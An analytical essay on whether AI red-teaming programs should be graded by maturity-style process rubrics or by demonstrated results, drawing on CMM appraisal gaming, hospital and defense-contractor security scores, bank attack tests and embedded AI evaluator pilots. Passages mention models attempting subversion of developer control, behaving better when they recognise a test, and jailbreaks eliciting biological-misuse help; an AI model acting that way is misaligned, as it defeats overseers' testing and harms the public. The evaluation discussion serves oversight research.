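An appraiser who asked for proof would get a signed contract, an invoice and a report dated before the release, all accurate. The testers would truthfully confirm in an interview that they had done the work.

The rubric's designer could add conditions, such as ten days of testing on the release version. This is worth doing because it raises the minimum needed to qualify, but a developer that only wants the points will arrange exactly ten days. No wording can make testers inventive or make executives take them seriously, which is one reason some people would rather grade results.

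### Coached staff and bought ratings

Koch interviewed several lead appraisers, who head the teams that assign CMM levels. One, identified by a pseudonym, described a meeting about ten years earlier with a company she believed was at level 1. An executive asked, "How much for a Level 2?" She walked out, but the appraiser who had come with her stayed, and the company got its rating.

Another appraiser discovered that managers had coached all the developers he was interviewing. He stopped the interviews and began naming each person he wanted to see just before their interview. He thought the company was good enough to earn its level without the coaching.

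Much of the exaggeration Koch found was less brazen. Appraisers usually looked at 10 to 30 percent of a company's projects, yet every service company he interviewed claimed its level for the whole firm. Ratings never expired, even though some Indian companies were adding 50 or 60 developers a week. A manager at OnStar, General Motors' vehicle communications division, told Koch that OnStar staff had to teach a manager from a level 5 supplier how to write a test plan.

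In *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*, O'Connell (2000) described similar habits among contractors facing evaluation. They gave deliberately vague answers, offered unsuitable projects as samples and coached their staff.

These accounts agree on the methods of gaming but don't establish how common it was. Officials at the Software Engineering Institute denied to Koch that companies were exaggerating, and the quality manager of its appraisal program would acknowledge only one recent case of an appraiser losing a license for awarding an undeserved level. But the Institute didn't monitor what companies claimed about their levels, so its denial is weak evidence.

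### Symbolic adoption in US hospitals

Angst and colleagues studied the difference between symbolic adoption of a security practice, which is done for show, and substantive adoption, which builds the practice into daily work. They compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm sticker on the window and no alarm. US hospitals suited the study because the law requires them to protect patient data but leaves them much freedom in how they do it.

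The researchers combined records on more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 with 938 data breaches. For each hospital, they counted how many of ten security technologies, such as firewalls and encryption, it had in use. Hospitals with more of these technologies had a higher risk of a breach at the start of the period, contrary to what the researchers expected, and the relationship didn't improve over time. To check whether breaches were prompting hospitals to buy more security, the researchers shifted the years they compared, and the results barely changed.

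They then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. In the first group, having more security technology was associated with a risk that rose over the years. In the second, the trend was statistically indistinguishable from flat. By 2013, the estimated probability of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher in the first group. Older, smaller, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be in that group, which fitted the researchers' theory of which hospitals adopt security technology for show. The researchers had expected the same of teaching hospitals, but those were more likely to be in the safer group.

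A count of a hospital's security technologies resembles a simple maturity score, so the finding that higher counts were not associated with fewer breaches is evidence against checklists. Detection bias could explain this result, since a hospital with better monitoring may notice more of its breaches.

The evidence that symbolic adoption was the cause is weaker. The researchers had no direct measure of whether staff used the systems properly. They inferred symbolic adoption from the breach records, so one group was bound to look worse, and that group's typical traits might equally point to old equipment or a shortage of skilled staff. They also counted a breach at a parent organization against every hospital it ran, which inflates the number of breaches. Only about 2 percent of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so a gap of 38 points implies that the riskier group contained at most roughly one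 hospital in eighteen.

### Defense contractors' own scores

Defense contractors that keep sensitive unclassified information on their own networks have to meet NIST security requirements. For years the Pentagon largely relied on contractors' own claims that they complied. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before they awarded a contract.

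The auditors selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen turned out to be irrelevant, for example because their contracts had expired, so the auditors assessed the other nine. They found deficiencies at all nine, in areas such as passwords and the repair of known vulnerabilities. They hadn't picked the companies at random, so nobody can project a failure rate for the industry. Even if they had, nine failures out of nine would have been compatible with more than a quarter of contractors having no such problems.

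A self-assigned score can be far from accurate. MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, gave itself 104 on a scale that runs up to 110 and goes well below zero. The company then learned from an outside audit that it had failed to implement 78 percent of the required measures and that its real score was -142. It continued to report 104, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

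The company's head of security started the lawsuit that followed. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* announced the settlement but does not indicate that anyone's data was compromised. The company's failure was also more basic than box-ticking, because it hadn't met even the wording of most requirements.

The Pentagon moved toward checking such claims through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was due to require independent assessments of many contractors from November 10, 2026. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, reports that the Pentagon suspended this requirement in July, kept the self-assessments, and began a 60-day review focused on cost and complexity for smaller contractors. In October, its task force outlined steps to fix long-standing problems with the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers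 path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Defense contractors' self-assessed CMMC scores had risen to an all-time high by August, though the contractors themselves doubted them (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). Some of the rise may reflect better security, but without outside assessments the Pentagon has no good way to tell how much.

### Security theater and the illusion of control

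Michael Feffer and colleagues made a similar criticism of AI red teaming in their 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found that exercises varied widely in their purpose, in who did the testing and in what decisions followed. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible AI risk came close to security theater, meaning visible activity that reassures people without making them safer.

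AI red teaming is more structured now. Some testing platforms keep a detailed record of every finding, and six US developers have promised the White House outside assessments of their controls. But a developer could keep that promise with a very light engagement and still get full marks on an item like "external red team engaged before release".

Packt's *Understanding the illusion of control*, part of a manual for security red teams, warns that a standard maturity model can create an illusion of control, and that moving up its levels may be counterproductive, "especially when it comes to red teaming." One likely reason is that a red team is most useful when it finds problems that nobody in the organization has listed, which it is less likely to do if it spends its time satisfying a list.

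The manual does recommend having a model, measuring against it and improving, and it tells teams to accept or reject parts of the model as they see fit. A team can do that with a private planning tool, but a company bidding for a contract can't reject the parts of a model that its customer uses to choose suppliers.

### Whether the stakes and the appraisal are to blame

Defenders of maturity models mostly accept that gaming happens. Humphrey told Koch that when a simple number has a lot of money attached to it, "someone's going to cheat." Defenders blame buyers who demand a level without understanding it, and appraisers who don't look hard enough. In *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO*, Presson (2004) called a flat requirement to report a level a "garbage requirement". He also doubted that an organization producing garbage could reach level 5, let alone stay there,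 given the cost and difficulty.

Some evidence supports blaming the appraisal. Jesse Martak, who ran a software group in Westinghouse's defense business, told Koch that the original questionnaire was easy to cram for. When trained appraisers took over in 1991, Martak warned his managers that they couldn't fool a good one. He later became an appraiser himself, so he may be partial. Angst and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which US hospitals that faced active inspection and enforcement were more likely to adopt quality management programs in earnest. In the MORSECORP case, an outside audit found that a score was wrong by 246 points.

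Good appraisal is expensive, though. In 2004, Koch put the price of a CMM assessment at about $100,000, and cost was one of the Pentagon's concerns when it reviewed CMMC. Appraisers also depend on the companies that hire them. One told Koch that some Chinese consulting firms promised their clients a certain level and then expected him to award it.

Even an honest and thorough appraiser would have to pass the three-day engagement, because the developer did hire an external red team before release. Stricter appraisal can catch false claims and coached interviews, but to catch box-ticking, the appraiser must be allowed to judge whether the testing was any good. The appraiser would then be grading the red team's performance as well as its practices.

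There is less evidence about the effect of stakes. The bought ratings and inflated scores came from companies competing for contracts, as the defenders would predict, but none of these accounts compares them with companies whose grades didn't matter. If the defenders are right, maturity models work only when nothing depends on the grade. But hospitals and regulators want a grade for red teaming so they can base decisions on it. Such a model could still help the head of a red team plan next year's work, but it couldn't help a hospital choose a developer.

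## The case for grading demonstrated performance

A hospital assessing an AI developer could ask what the developer's red team has found and missed, rather than which practices it follows. Supporters of performance grading judge a program by its results under test conditions and by what outsiders find after the team has finished. Under this approach, a developer that hires two contractors for three days gets credit only for the flaws they find, not for hiring them.

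### Measuring results before practices

The best-known version of this argument in software comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim founded and Google later bought. Their 2018 book *Accelerate* argues that maturity models treat improvement as progress toward a final stage, prescribe much the same path for every organization, and reward organizations for installing tools and practices regardless of the results. It proposes measuring results first, then using statistics to identify which capabilities are associated with good results.

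The DORA researchers chose four measures: how often a team releases changes, how long finished code takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure, and how quickly the team restores service. Two of these concern speed and two concern stability, so a team can't look good by rushing out broken code or by hardly releasing anything. The researchers used about 23,000 survey responses to identify 24 capabilities, such as automated testing, that they linked to better performance. A team could start with whichever one was holding it back. DORA also sorted teams into low, medium and high performers, which resemble maturity levels, but a team's group depended on its results.

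Practices should be checked against results before a rubric awards points for them. Many companies require a manager or a review board outside the team to approve each software change, and a process rubric could easily reward that. DORA found that teams with this requirement were slower and that their changes failed about as often as everyone else's.

In the survey, the same people reported both their practices and their results, so anyone proud of their team might have exaggerated both. A survey also can't easily show which caused which. Software teams release changes weekly or even daily, which gives researchers plenty of results to count. Serious AI failures are too rare to count this way, so anyone grading red teams by results has to use a test to produce them.

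### Staged attacks on banks

Financial regulators have the same problem, because a bank may go years without a catastrophic break-in. The Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme of staged attacks, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, in 2018.

In a TIBER-EU test, a specialist firm studies who is likely to attack the bank and how. A hired red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems for about three months. Only a few of the bank's staff know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. If the red team gets stuck, the staff who know can give it a "leg-up", such as a password that a criminal with more time would eventually have stolen, so that it doesn't spend the whole test on one obstacle. Afterwards both sides go through the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix what went wrong.

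The authority that oversees the test confirms that the test met the requirements, but nobody passes or fails. The detailed results stay confidential, so customers can't use them to compare banks. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (also called DORA, but unrelated to the research group) has required financial institutions selected by the authorities to undergo such tests at least every three years.

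These tests grade a bank's defenders. Outsiders could grade a developer's AI red team in a similar way by attacking a model after the team had finished with it. Any serious flaw they found would be one the team had missed, or one it had reported and the developer had left in place. The developer's records should show which. Both kinds of flaw would count against the program, but only a missed flaw would count against the red team.

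### What outside evaluators of AI may see and publish

Outside testing of AI began with individual models, which are also the subject of all the tests described here. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of hacking skill, deception and planning laboratory work, among other things. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body without regulatory powers, tests models and their safeguards with developers' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the UK institute and its US counterpart, and that it included outside findings in its published reports on models "where possible and relevant".

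In autumn 2026, outsiders began to get access to the companies as well. Anthropic gave employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), describes the terms in detail. Anthropic's other evaluators see less, and those on its lowest tier need its approval to publish.

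A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR and three other organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project on OpenAI's own tests.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
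|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| May see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training versions and data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
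| May publish | Its own analysis, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Company may remove | Information in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May say about limits | What access it really had and whether redactions were justified | How redactions affected its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |
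| Judges | Anthropic's level of risk, its incidents and its safeguards | Four claims about subversion and whether OpenAI could detect it | OpenAI's own alignment tests |

The two remaining pilots differ in purpose. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also argued that the pilots fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

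None of these arrangements produces a grade for a red teaming program. Transluce's pilot comes closest, because it will examine the scope and quality of the tests OpenAI runs on its own models. If Transluce finds deception that those tests missed, the public will learn something about OpenAI's testing as well as about the model. But the pilot will spend six weeks on one family of tests, so it won't cover the whole program.

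METR has historically focused on measuring what AI agents can do, but over the past year it has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but largely because of evidence from elsewhere. It found the report's own evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An organization can therefore reach the right answer by a poor method, so judging methods by their results can mislead. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

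### One model on one day

A test result goes out of date once the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Testing only the finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

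Supporters of performance grading can reply that this calls for earlier and more frequent tests, and the pilots at OpenAI do extend into training. Results from five releases would be much better evidence about a program than a single result, provided the team and its methods stayed much the same. However, a new developer would not yet have those results.

### Effort and access

A test result also depends on how hard the testers tried and what the company let them see. In 2025, METR complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model and expected that more work would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

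The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how much a test's result can depend on its length. The institute's testers needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that reliably got one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later. The first model would have failed a one-hour test and the second would have passed it, but both would have failed a two-day test.

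Red-teaming results are more useful if evaluators report the effort along with the finding. A buyer learns more from "experts broke it in seven hours with ordinary access" than from "experts broke it". A grading scheme could also set the hours and access in advance and, as in bank testing, give a team that gets stuck a "leg-up" past the obstacle so that it doesn't use all its hours there.

Extra hours won't help much if a model behaves better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research lists this among the limitations of testing finished models. Its pilot at OpenAI will therefore also look at how models behave in internal use, where they have less reason to suspect a test.

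### Separating the program from the model

A developer whose model has few flaws to begin with could have a lazy red team and still do well when outsiders test the model. Suppose developer A's model has ten serious flaws and its red team finds five, while developer B's has 100 and its team finds 90. Both developers fix everything their teams report. Outsiders then find 60 percent of what remains, which is three flaws at A and six at B. By that count, A has the better program, although its team missed half the flaws and B's missed only a tenth.

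A fairer measure is the share of all known flaws that the developer's own team found first. A's team found five of eight first (63 percent) and B's found 90 of 96 (94 percent), so this measure correctly ranks B above A. The comparison works only if both developers keep honest records and outsiders put equal effort into testing each, and a team could inflate its share by logging trivial flaws. So performance grading still needs some of the record keeping that supporters of staged grading care about.

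A model can also look safe because it isn't capable of much. 春夏冬 describes an October review in which METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehavior by Anthropic's models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's method would have reliably detected a high risk. Evaluators with enough access can therefore tell a good program from a lucky one, but METR had to examine the company's reasoning to do so, because a test score alone wouldn't have shown the difference.

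### Redaction and comparison

Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgment. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have come away more reassured than METR did.

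Evaluators can limit the damage from redactions by saying when they matter. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions, including their scope and the reasons given for them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, goes further and wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones.

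Comparing two developers is harder than trusting one report because each company negotiates its own terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for security, but the published results might then describe one developer's system after repairs and another's before them. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under a shared standard, which would at least make such differences visible.

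The evaluators also disagree about what to examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes checking developers' specific safety claims. Cotra thinks the companies' current claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and would rather have evaluators investigate the main questions about risk themselves. Her approach seems better suited to comparison, since a developer that makes modest claims can satisfy all of them and still be more dangerous than a competitor that fails an ambitious one.

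### Developers nobody tests

Small developers may not attract serious outside testing. If a grade were just the number of flaws outsiders found, a developer whose models nobody had examined would get a perfect score. A sensible scheme would mark that developer "untested", but that wouldn't help a hospital whose preferred supplier is a 30-person company.

Money is a large part of the problem. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. Donors are unlikely to support such work at hundreds of small firms. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that testing a complete AI agent, including the software around the model, remains expensive. Anthropic would like a pooled fund or governments to pay for evaluators, but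 neither source exists yet, so it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support by December 15, 2026.

Regulators could select which developers must undergo testing, as European authorities do with banks, but they would probably start with the largest. For some time, buyers will have to rely mainly on process grades to judge most small suppliers.

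## Evidence on CMM levels and software defects

Buyers who have to rely on process grades need to know whether higher grades are associated with fewer failures. AI red teaming programs are too new for anyone to know, but software companies have used CMM levels for decades, and researchers have compared those levels with defects in the companies' products.

### Twenty years in one organization

The most detailed evidence comes from *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* by Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, which covers twenty years of work at one division of a large information technology company. The division was building an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines of code for one customer. During that time, appraisers from outside the division found that it rose from CMM level 1 to level 5.

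The researchers had records of 7,545 defects. Testers at the division and the customer found 6,190 of them before the customer accepted the software (development defects), and users found the other 1,355 afterwards (production defects). Each defect had a severity rating on a four-point scale, which both companies reviewed. The researchers counted crashes and functional failures as severe, and minor or cosmetic errors as not severe. About 58 percent of development defects and 61 percent of production defects were severe.

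They then estimated the chance that a defect, once found, was severe. Their model controlled for each project's size and complexity and for how ambiguous the customer's requirements were. On an average project, each additional CMM level lowered that chance by about 2.7 percentage points in development and 14 points in production. The estimated share of severe defects in production fell from 80 percent at level 1 to 26 percent at level 5.

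The production figure is more useful for judging maturity grades because a severe production defect is close to what a buyer fears most, a serious flaw that testing should have caught before release.

### Complex projects and unclear requirements

Projects varied widely around the average. The table shows the researchers' estimates of the share of defects that were severe. "High" and "low" mean half a standard deviation above or below the average, so these are ordinary projects.

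| Type of project | Development, level 1 | Development, level 5 | Production, level 1 | Production, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 63.6% | 52.8% | 80.0% | 26.2% |
| Low complexity | 61.3% | 60.2% | 76.7% | 36.9% |
| High complexity | 65.8% | 45.4% | 83.0% | 17.4% |
| Small | 58.1% | 61.3% | 78.7% | 33.2% |
| Large | 68.9% | 44.3% | 81.2% | 20.0% |
| Clear requirements | 64.0% | 46.6% | 77.8% | 23.6% |
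| Ambiguous requirements | 63.2% | 59.0% | 82.0% | 28.9% |

In development, a higher CMM level made a large difference on complex projects and almost none on simple ones. The same was true of large projects compared with small ones. The researchers argue that big, complicated projects need the reviews and coordination that the CMM requires, while a small team with a simple task can do good work without them.

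Higher CMM levels reduced the share of severe defects less when requirements were ambiguous. The division's engineers and the customer rated each project's requirements before work began, from 1, where the programmers would use the software themselves, to 5, where the requirements were ambiguous, incomplete and changing quickly. Between CMM level 1 and level 5, the share of development defects that were severe fell by about 17 percentage points when requirements were clear, but by only about four when they were ambiguous. The researchers reasoned that a careful process can't help much if nobody has settled what the software is supposed to do.

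This pattern did not appear in production, where the share of defects that were severe fell steeply whether or not the requirements were clear. Harter and colleagues suggest that good work in development carries over into production and outweighs the effect of ambiguity. That explanation is a guess that doesn't fit very well, because poor work on ambiguous projects should carry over too. The pattern is a reason to suspect that process grades are less informative to buyers when the goal is unclear, as it often is in AI red teaming, but the pattern holds for only half of the evidence.

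### Other explanations for the improvement

The division's CMM level mostly rose over time. Over two decades, testing tools improve and people get to know the system and the customer, so defects might have become less severe even without the CMM. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of releases had no statistically significant effect, and the division used one programming language throughout and reused no code. But they did not include the year in their model.

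In year 13 the division dropped from level 3 to level 2, and a year later it was back at level 3. This provides a partial check on whether time alone explains the improvement. If it did, the share of defects that were severe should have kept falling through the drop. Harter and colleagues plotted levels and defects over the whole period and report that severe defects made up a larger share when the level was lower. This favors the CMM explanation only slightly, because they didn't analyze the drop separately, and whatever caused it, such as a reorganization, might also have made the division's defects worse.

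The researchers also measured the share of defects that were severe, not the number. If a project at level 1 logs 64 severe defects and 36 minor ones, and a later project logs 64 severe defects and 57 minor ones, the severe share drops from 64 to 53 percent, although users are no better off. A mature organization could produce this pattern by recording cosmetic errors more diligently. However, a share is less prone than a count to one form of detection bias, because it stays the same if better testing finds more defects of every kind in equal proportion.

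The result for development is also statistically fragile. Before any adjustment, the correlation between CMM level and severity was practically zero (-0.009). The division took on more complex software as it matured, so the effect of its level appears only after the model controls for complexity. The p-value for the average effect was 0.03, but the researchers used a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the direction they predicted. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The production result is firmer, with a correlation of -0.15 before adjustment and a p-value below 0.01 after it.

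Both results also rest on fewer cases than the 7,545 defects suggest, because all the defects in a project share its CMM level and the averages in the paper imply only about 70 software products. Half of the production defects came from software the division built at around level 2 or lower. The estimates for level 5 also depend partly on the researchers' assumption that the levels are evenly spaced, although the Software Engineering Institute describes them only as ordered.

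Studying a single organization helped because its hiring policies and management structure stayed much the same for twenty years, whereas they would differ along with the CMM level in a comparison of different companies. But this organization kept up its improvement program throughout and reached the top level. A company that hurried to level 3 to qualify for a contract may not have had the same results.

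### What happened to the number of defects

*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998) examined 30 products that the systems integration division of an information technology company built between 1984 and 1996. Defect rates fell significantly as the division improved its processes, but each improvement helped less than the one before. The researchers thought much of the benefit might come from the initial efforts.

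In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) reported that higher maturity was associated with higher quality in 30 products from one company. Reaching a higher level took extra effort, but the savings from having fewer defects were greater.

Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, studied 33 products and separated defects by the stage at which they were found. Products from periods of higher process maturity had better quality in development, in the customer's acceptance tests and in production. The evidence was weakest for production, where the one-tailed p-value was 0.058 by one method and 0.036 by another. In the later study of severity, however, the effect was strongest in production.

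These papers describe their research sites in very similar terms, and the site of the severity study resembles them too. They may well all be about the same division, in which case they aren't four separate confirmations. The overlap would, however, help show what happened in that division. If both the total number of defects and the severe share fell there, the number of severe defects must have fallen too.

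Hewlett-Packard's experience suggests the opposite. The company set out to cut the density of defects found after release tenfold in five years, both overall and for critical and serious defects. According to figures Harter and colleagues quote, after nine years it had cut overall defect density sixfold but critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold. If it had started with 100 defects in a fixed amount of code, 40 of them serious, it would have ended with about 17, of which 16 were serious. An organization can therefore greatly improve its overall defect figures while mostly removing less serious defects.

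The two Hewlett-Packard figures may not be directly comparable, because one is a density and the other seems to be a count. If the company's code had more than doubled over those nine years, serious defects per line would have fallen by nearly as much as defects overall. The figures also concern process improvement in general, not movement between CMM levels. Even so, reporting only total defects could hide a program's disappointing record on serious ones.

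### What people in the industry reported

Harter and colleagues also cite a survey by James Herbsleb and others in which respondents credited better processes with significant reductions in defects. Goldenson and colleagues, who included Herbsleb, describe a survey of 138 people from 56 organizations in the United States and Canada, conducted one to three years after each organization's appraisal. Close to two-thirds of respondents from level 3 organizations called their products' quality excellent, compared with fewer than a tenth of those from organizations at level 1 or 2.

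People at level 3 also know what they are supposed to say about quality, and the researchers had no defect counts to check their answers against. The survey included project managers and senior developers as well as the managers in charge of process improvement, who might be expected to praise their own work. The groups gave much the same answers, which makes it less likely that one of them was deliberately boasting, but everyone in a company that has just reached level 3 may share a good mood.

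Customer satisfaction was lower at level 2 than at level 1, though the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers wondered whether level 2 companies had started restricting late changes to requirements, which customers might resent. More than 80 percent of respondents said that their software processes had not become more bureaucratic and that technical creativity had not suffered, which is some reassurance for anyone who worries that written procedures would stifle a red team.

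Case studies usually show larger gains than surveys do. Neusoft, a Chinese software company, reduced its defects from 0.85 to 0.1 per thousand lines of code between 2000 and 2005, which a published account attributes to its adoption of CMMI. Such accounts are nearly always success stories, partly because, as Bach complained, companies have little reason to publicize their failures. Goldenson and colleagues add that most organizations don't keep objective records of defects, and those that do tend to be reasonably mature already. There is therefore little data on companies at the bottom of the scale, which would be the natural comparison.

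### Comparisons between companies

Researchers can avoid depending on one division's history by comparing many companies. Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density*, found only a small, statistically insignificant difference between projects developed under CMMI and other projects. They concluded that process affects quality, but less than one might expect.

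*Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (Shah, 2014) covers 61 projects, 32 from companies with a CMMI appraisal and 29 from companies without one. The appraised group averaged 12.5 defects per thousand lines of code and the other group 13.5, but the appraised group had the higher median, at 13.5 compared with 13.1.

However, this comparison is weak evidence about maturity. A company with excellent processes may have no appraisal because none of its customers ask for a certificate, and an appraised company may be only at level 1. The results by level are more informative.

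| CMMI level | Projects | Average defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 14 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 9 | 11.7 |

The difference between levels 1 and 3 was statistically significant, but the difference between levels 3 and 5 was not. A study of so few projects could easily have missed a modest effect. Shah found a similar pattern in 93 NASA projects, which he sorted into low, medium and high process maturity. Defect density was significantly lower at medium than at low maturity, but the further drop at high maturity could have been due to chance. Both results fit the finding from the systems integration division that the early improvements help most.

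Across the 61 projects, defects were only 16 percent lower at level 5 than at level 1. Shah also quotes figures from Capers Jones, a consultant who collects data on software projects, in which delivered defects fall fifteenfold, from 0.75 per thousand lines at level 1 to 0.05 at level 5. The contrast is more striking because Jones's own firm supplied the data for the 61 projects.

The two sets of figures may measure different things. Jones's figures cover defects still in the software at delivery. Shah's thesis defines defect density by defects found, while the summary of the 2012 paper refers to defects delivered. The 61 projects' totals are much higher, which suggests that they include defects that testers caught and programmers fixed. If so, mature companies might make nearly as many mistakes as immature ones but catch far more of them before delivery. A buyer would then care about the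 fifteenfold drop in delivered defects rather than the 16 percent drop.

Both sets of numbers are open to doubt. Goldenson and colleagues describe how Jones compiled earlier figures from clients of the firm Software Productivity Research. If a project team had no records of its effort, the firm asked the team to reconstruct them from memory. If a company didn't count its defects, the firm estimated them from similar companies that did. Because such estimates assume that companies with similar processes have similar defects, they can build in the relationship a researcher hopes to test.

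Shah acknowledges that he had no control over data collection. The nine projects at level 1 had nearly identical defect densities, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around an average of 13.9, while the projects at level 3 varied almost nine times as much. This is odd because, according to the theory behind the CMM, results should vary most at level 1. The level 1 figures may have been estimates, or the nine projects may have been similar.

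Studies confined to the top level can't show whether defects fall as CMM levels rise, because they include no lower-level organizations for comparison. Agrawal and Chari analyzed 37 projects from four organizations, all at level 5, and found that most of the factors researchers had previously blamed for poor quality, delays and extra effort had less influence at that level.

### Whether an appraisal measures anything consistently

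A level can't predict defects well if appraisers assign it haphazardly. *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) examined 676 CMM assessments from January 2000 to April 2002, in which assessors had marked the CMM's process areas, such as project planning, as satisfied or not satisfied. It checked whether organizations that satisfied one area also tended to satisfy the related ones.

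Jung and Goldenson used Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how many items a test has and how strongly the answers correlate. For N items with an average correlation of r, alpha equals Nr / (1 + (N - 1)r). Five process areas with an average correlation of 0.64 would have an alpha of about 0.9, which Jung and Goldenson cite as the minimum for important decisions. The CMM's process areas scored above 0.9.

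The areas fell into three groups: level 2, level 3, and levels 4 and 5 together. The data therefore support the broad sequence of the CMM but give little reason to treat levels 4 and 5 as separate steps. Jung and Goldenson say researchers need to learn more about the difference between the two levels.

A high alpha doesn't show that two appraisal teams would give the same company the same level, because each company in the data had only one assessment. It also doesn't show that the levels are correct. Jung and Goldenson explicitly leave out systematic error, which pushes ratings in one direction. Suppose some companies coach their staff for every process area and pass them all, while others tell the truth and fail several. The coaching would make the ratings correlate more strongly, so alpha would rise even as the grades became less accurate. The calculation also doesn't use any data on defects.

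Goldenson and colleagues report two early trials of SPICE, an international standard for process assessment, in which two teams separately rated the same process in the same organization. The teams agreed on 77 percent of ratings in one trial and 78 percent in the other. Because some agreement would happen by chance, the researchers also calculated kappa, which is 0 when two teams agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.59 and 0.70, which they describe as moderate and substantial agreement.

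These figures are respectable, but they come from only two organizations, and a fuller analysis of the trials found less agreement on ratings at high capability levels. Under the guidelines for such trials, both teams also attend the same interviews and read the same documents. In a real appraisal, two teams might choose different projects and interview different people, which could lead to more disagreement.

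### The CMMI Institute's success rate

The largest collection of results by far comes from CMMI Institute, the organization that now runs CMMI. Its *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) covers 24,246 appraisals from 2020 to 2025 and 83,379 improvement goals. The report gives a success rate of 92 percent, counting the 88 percent of goals that organizations had achieved and the 4 percent that they would achieve soon.

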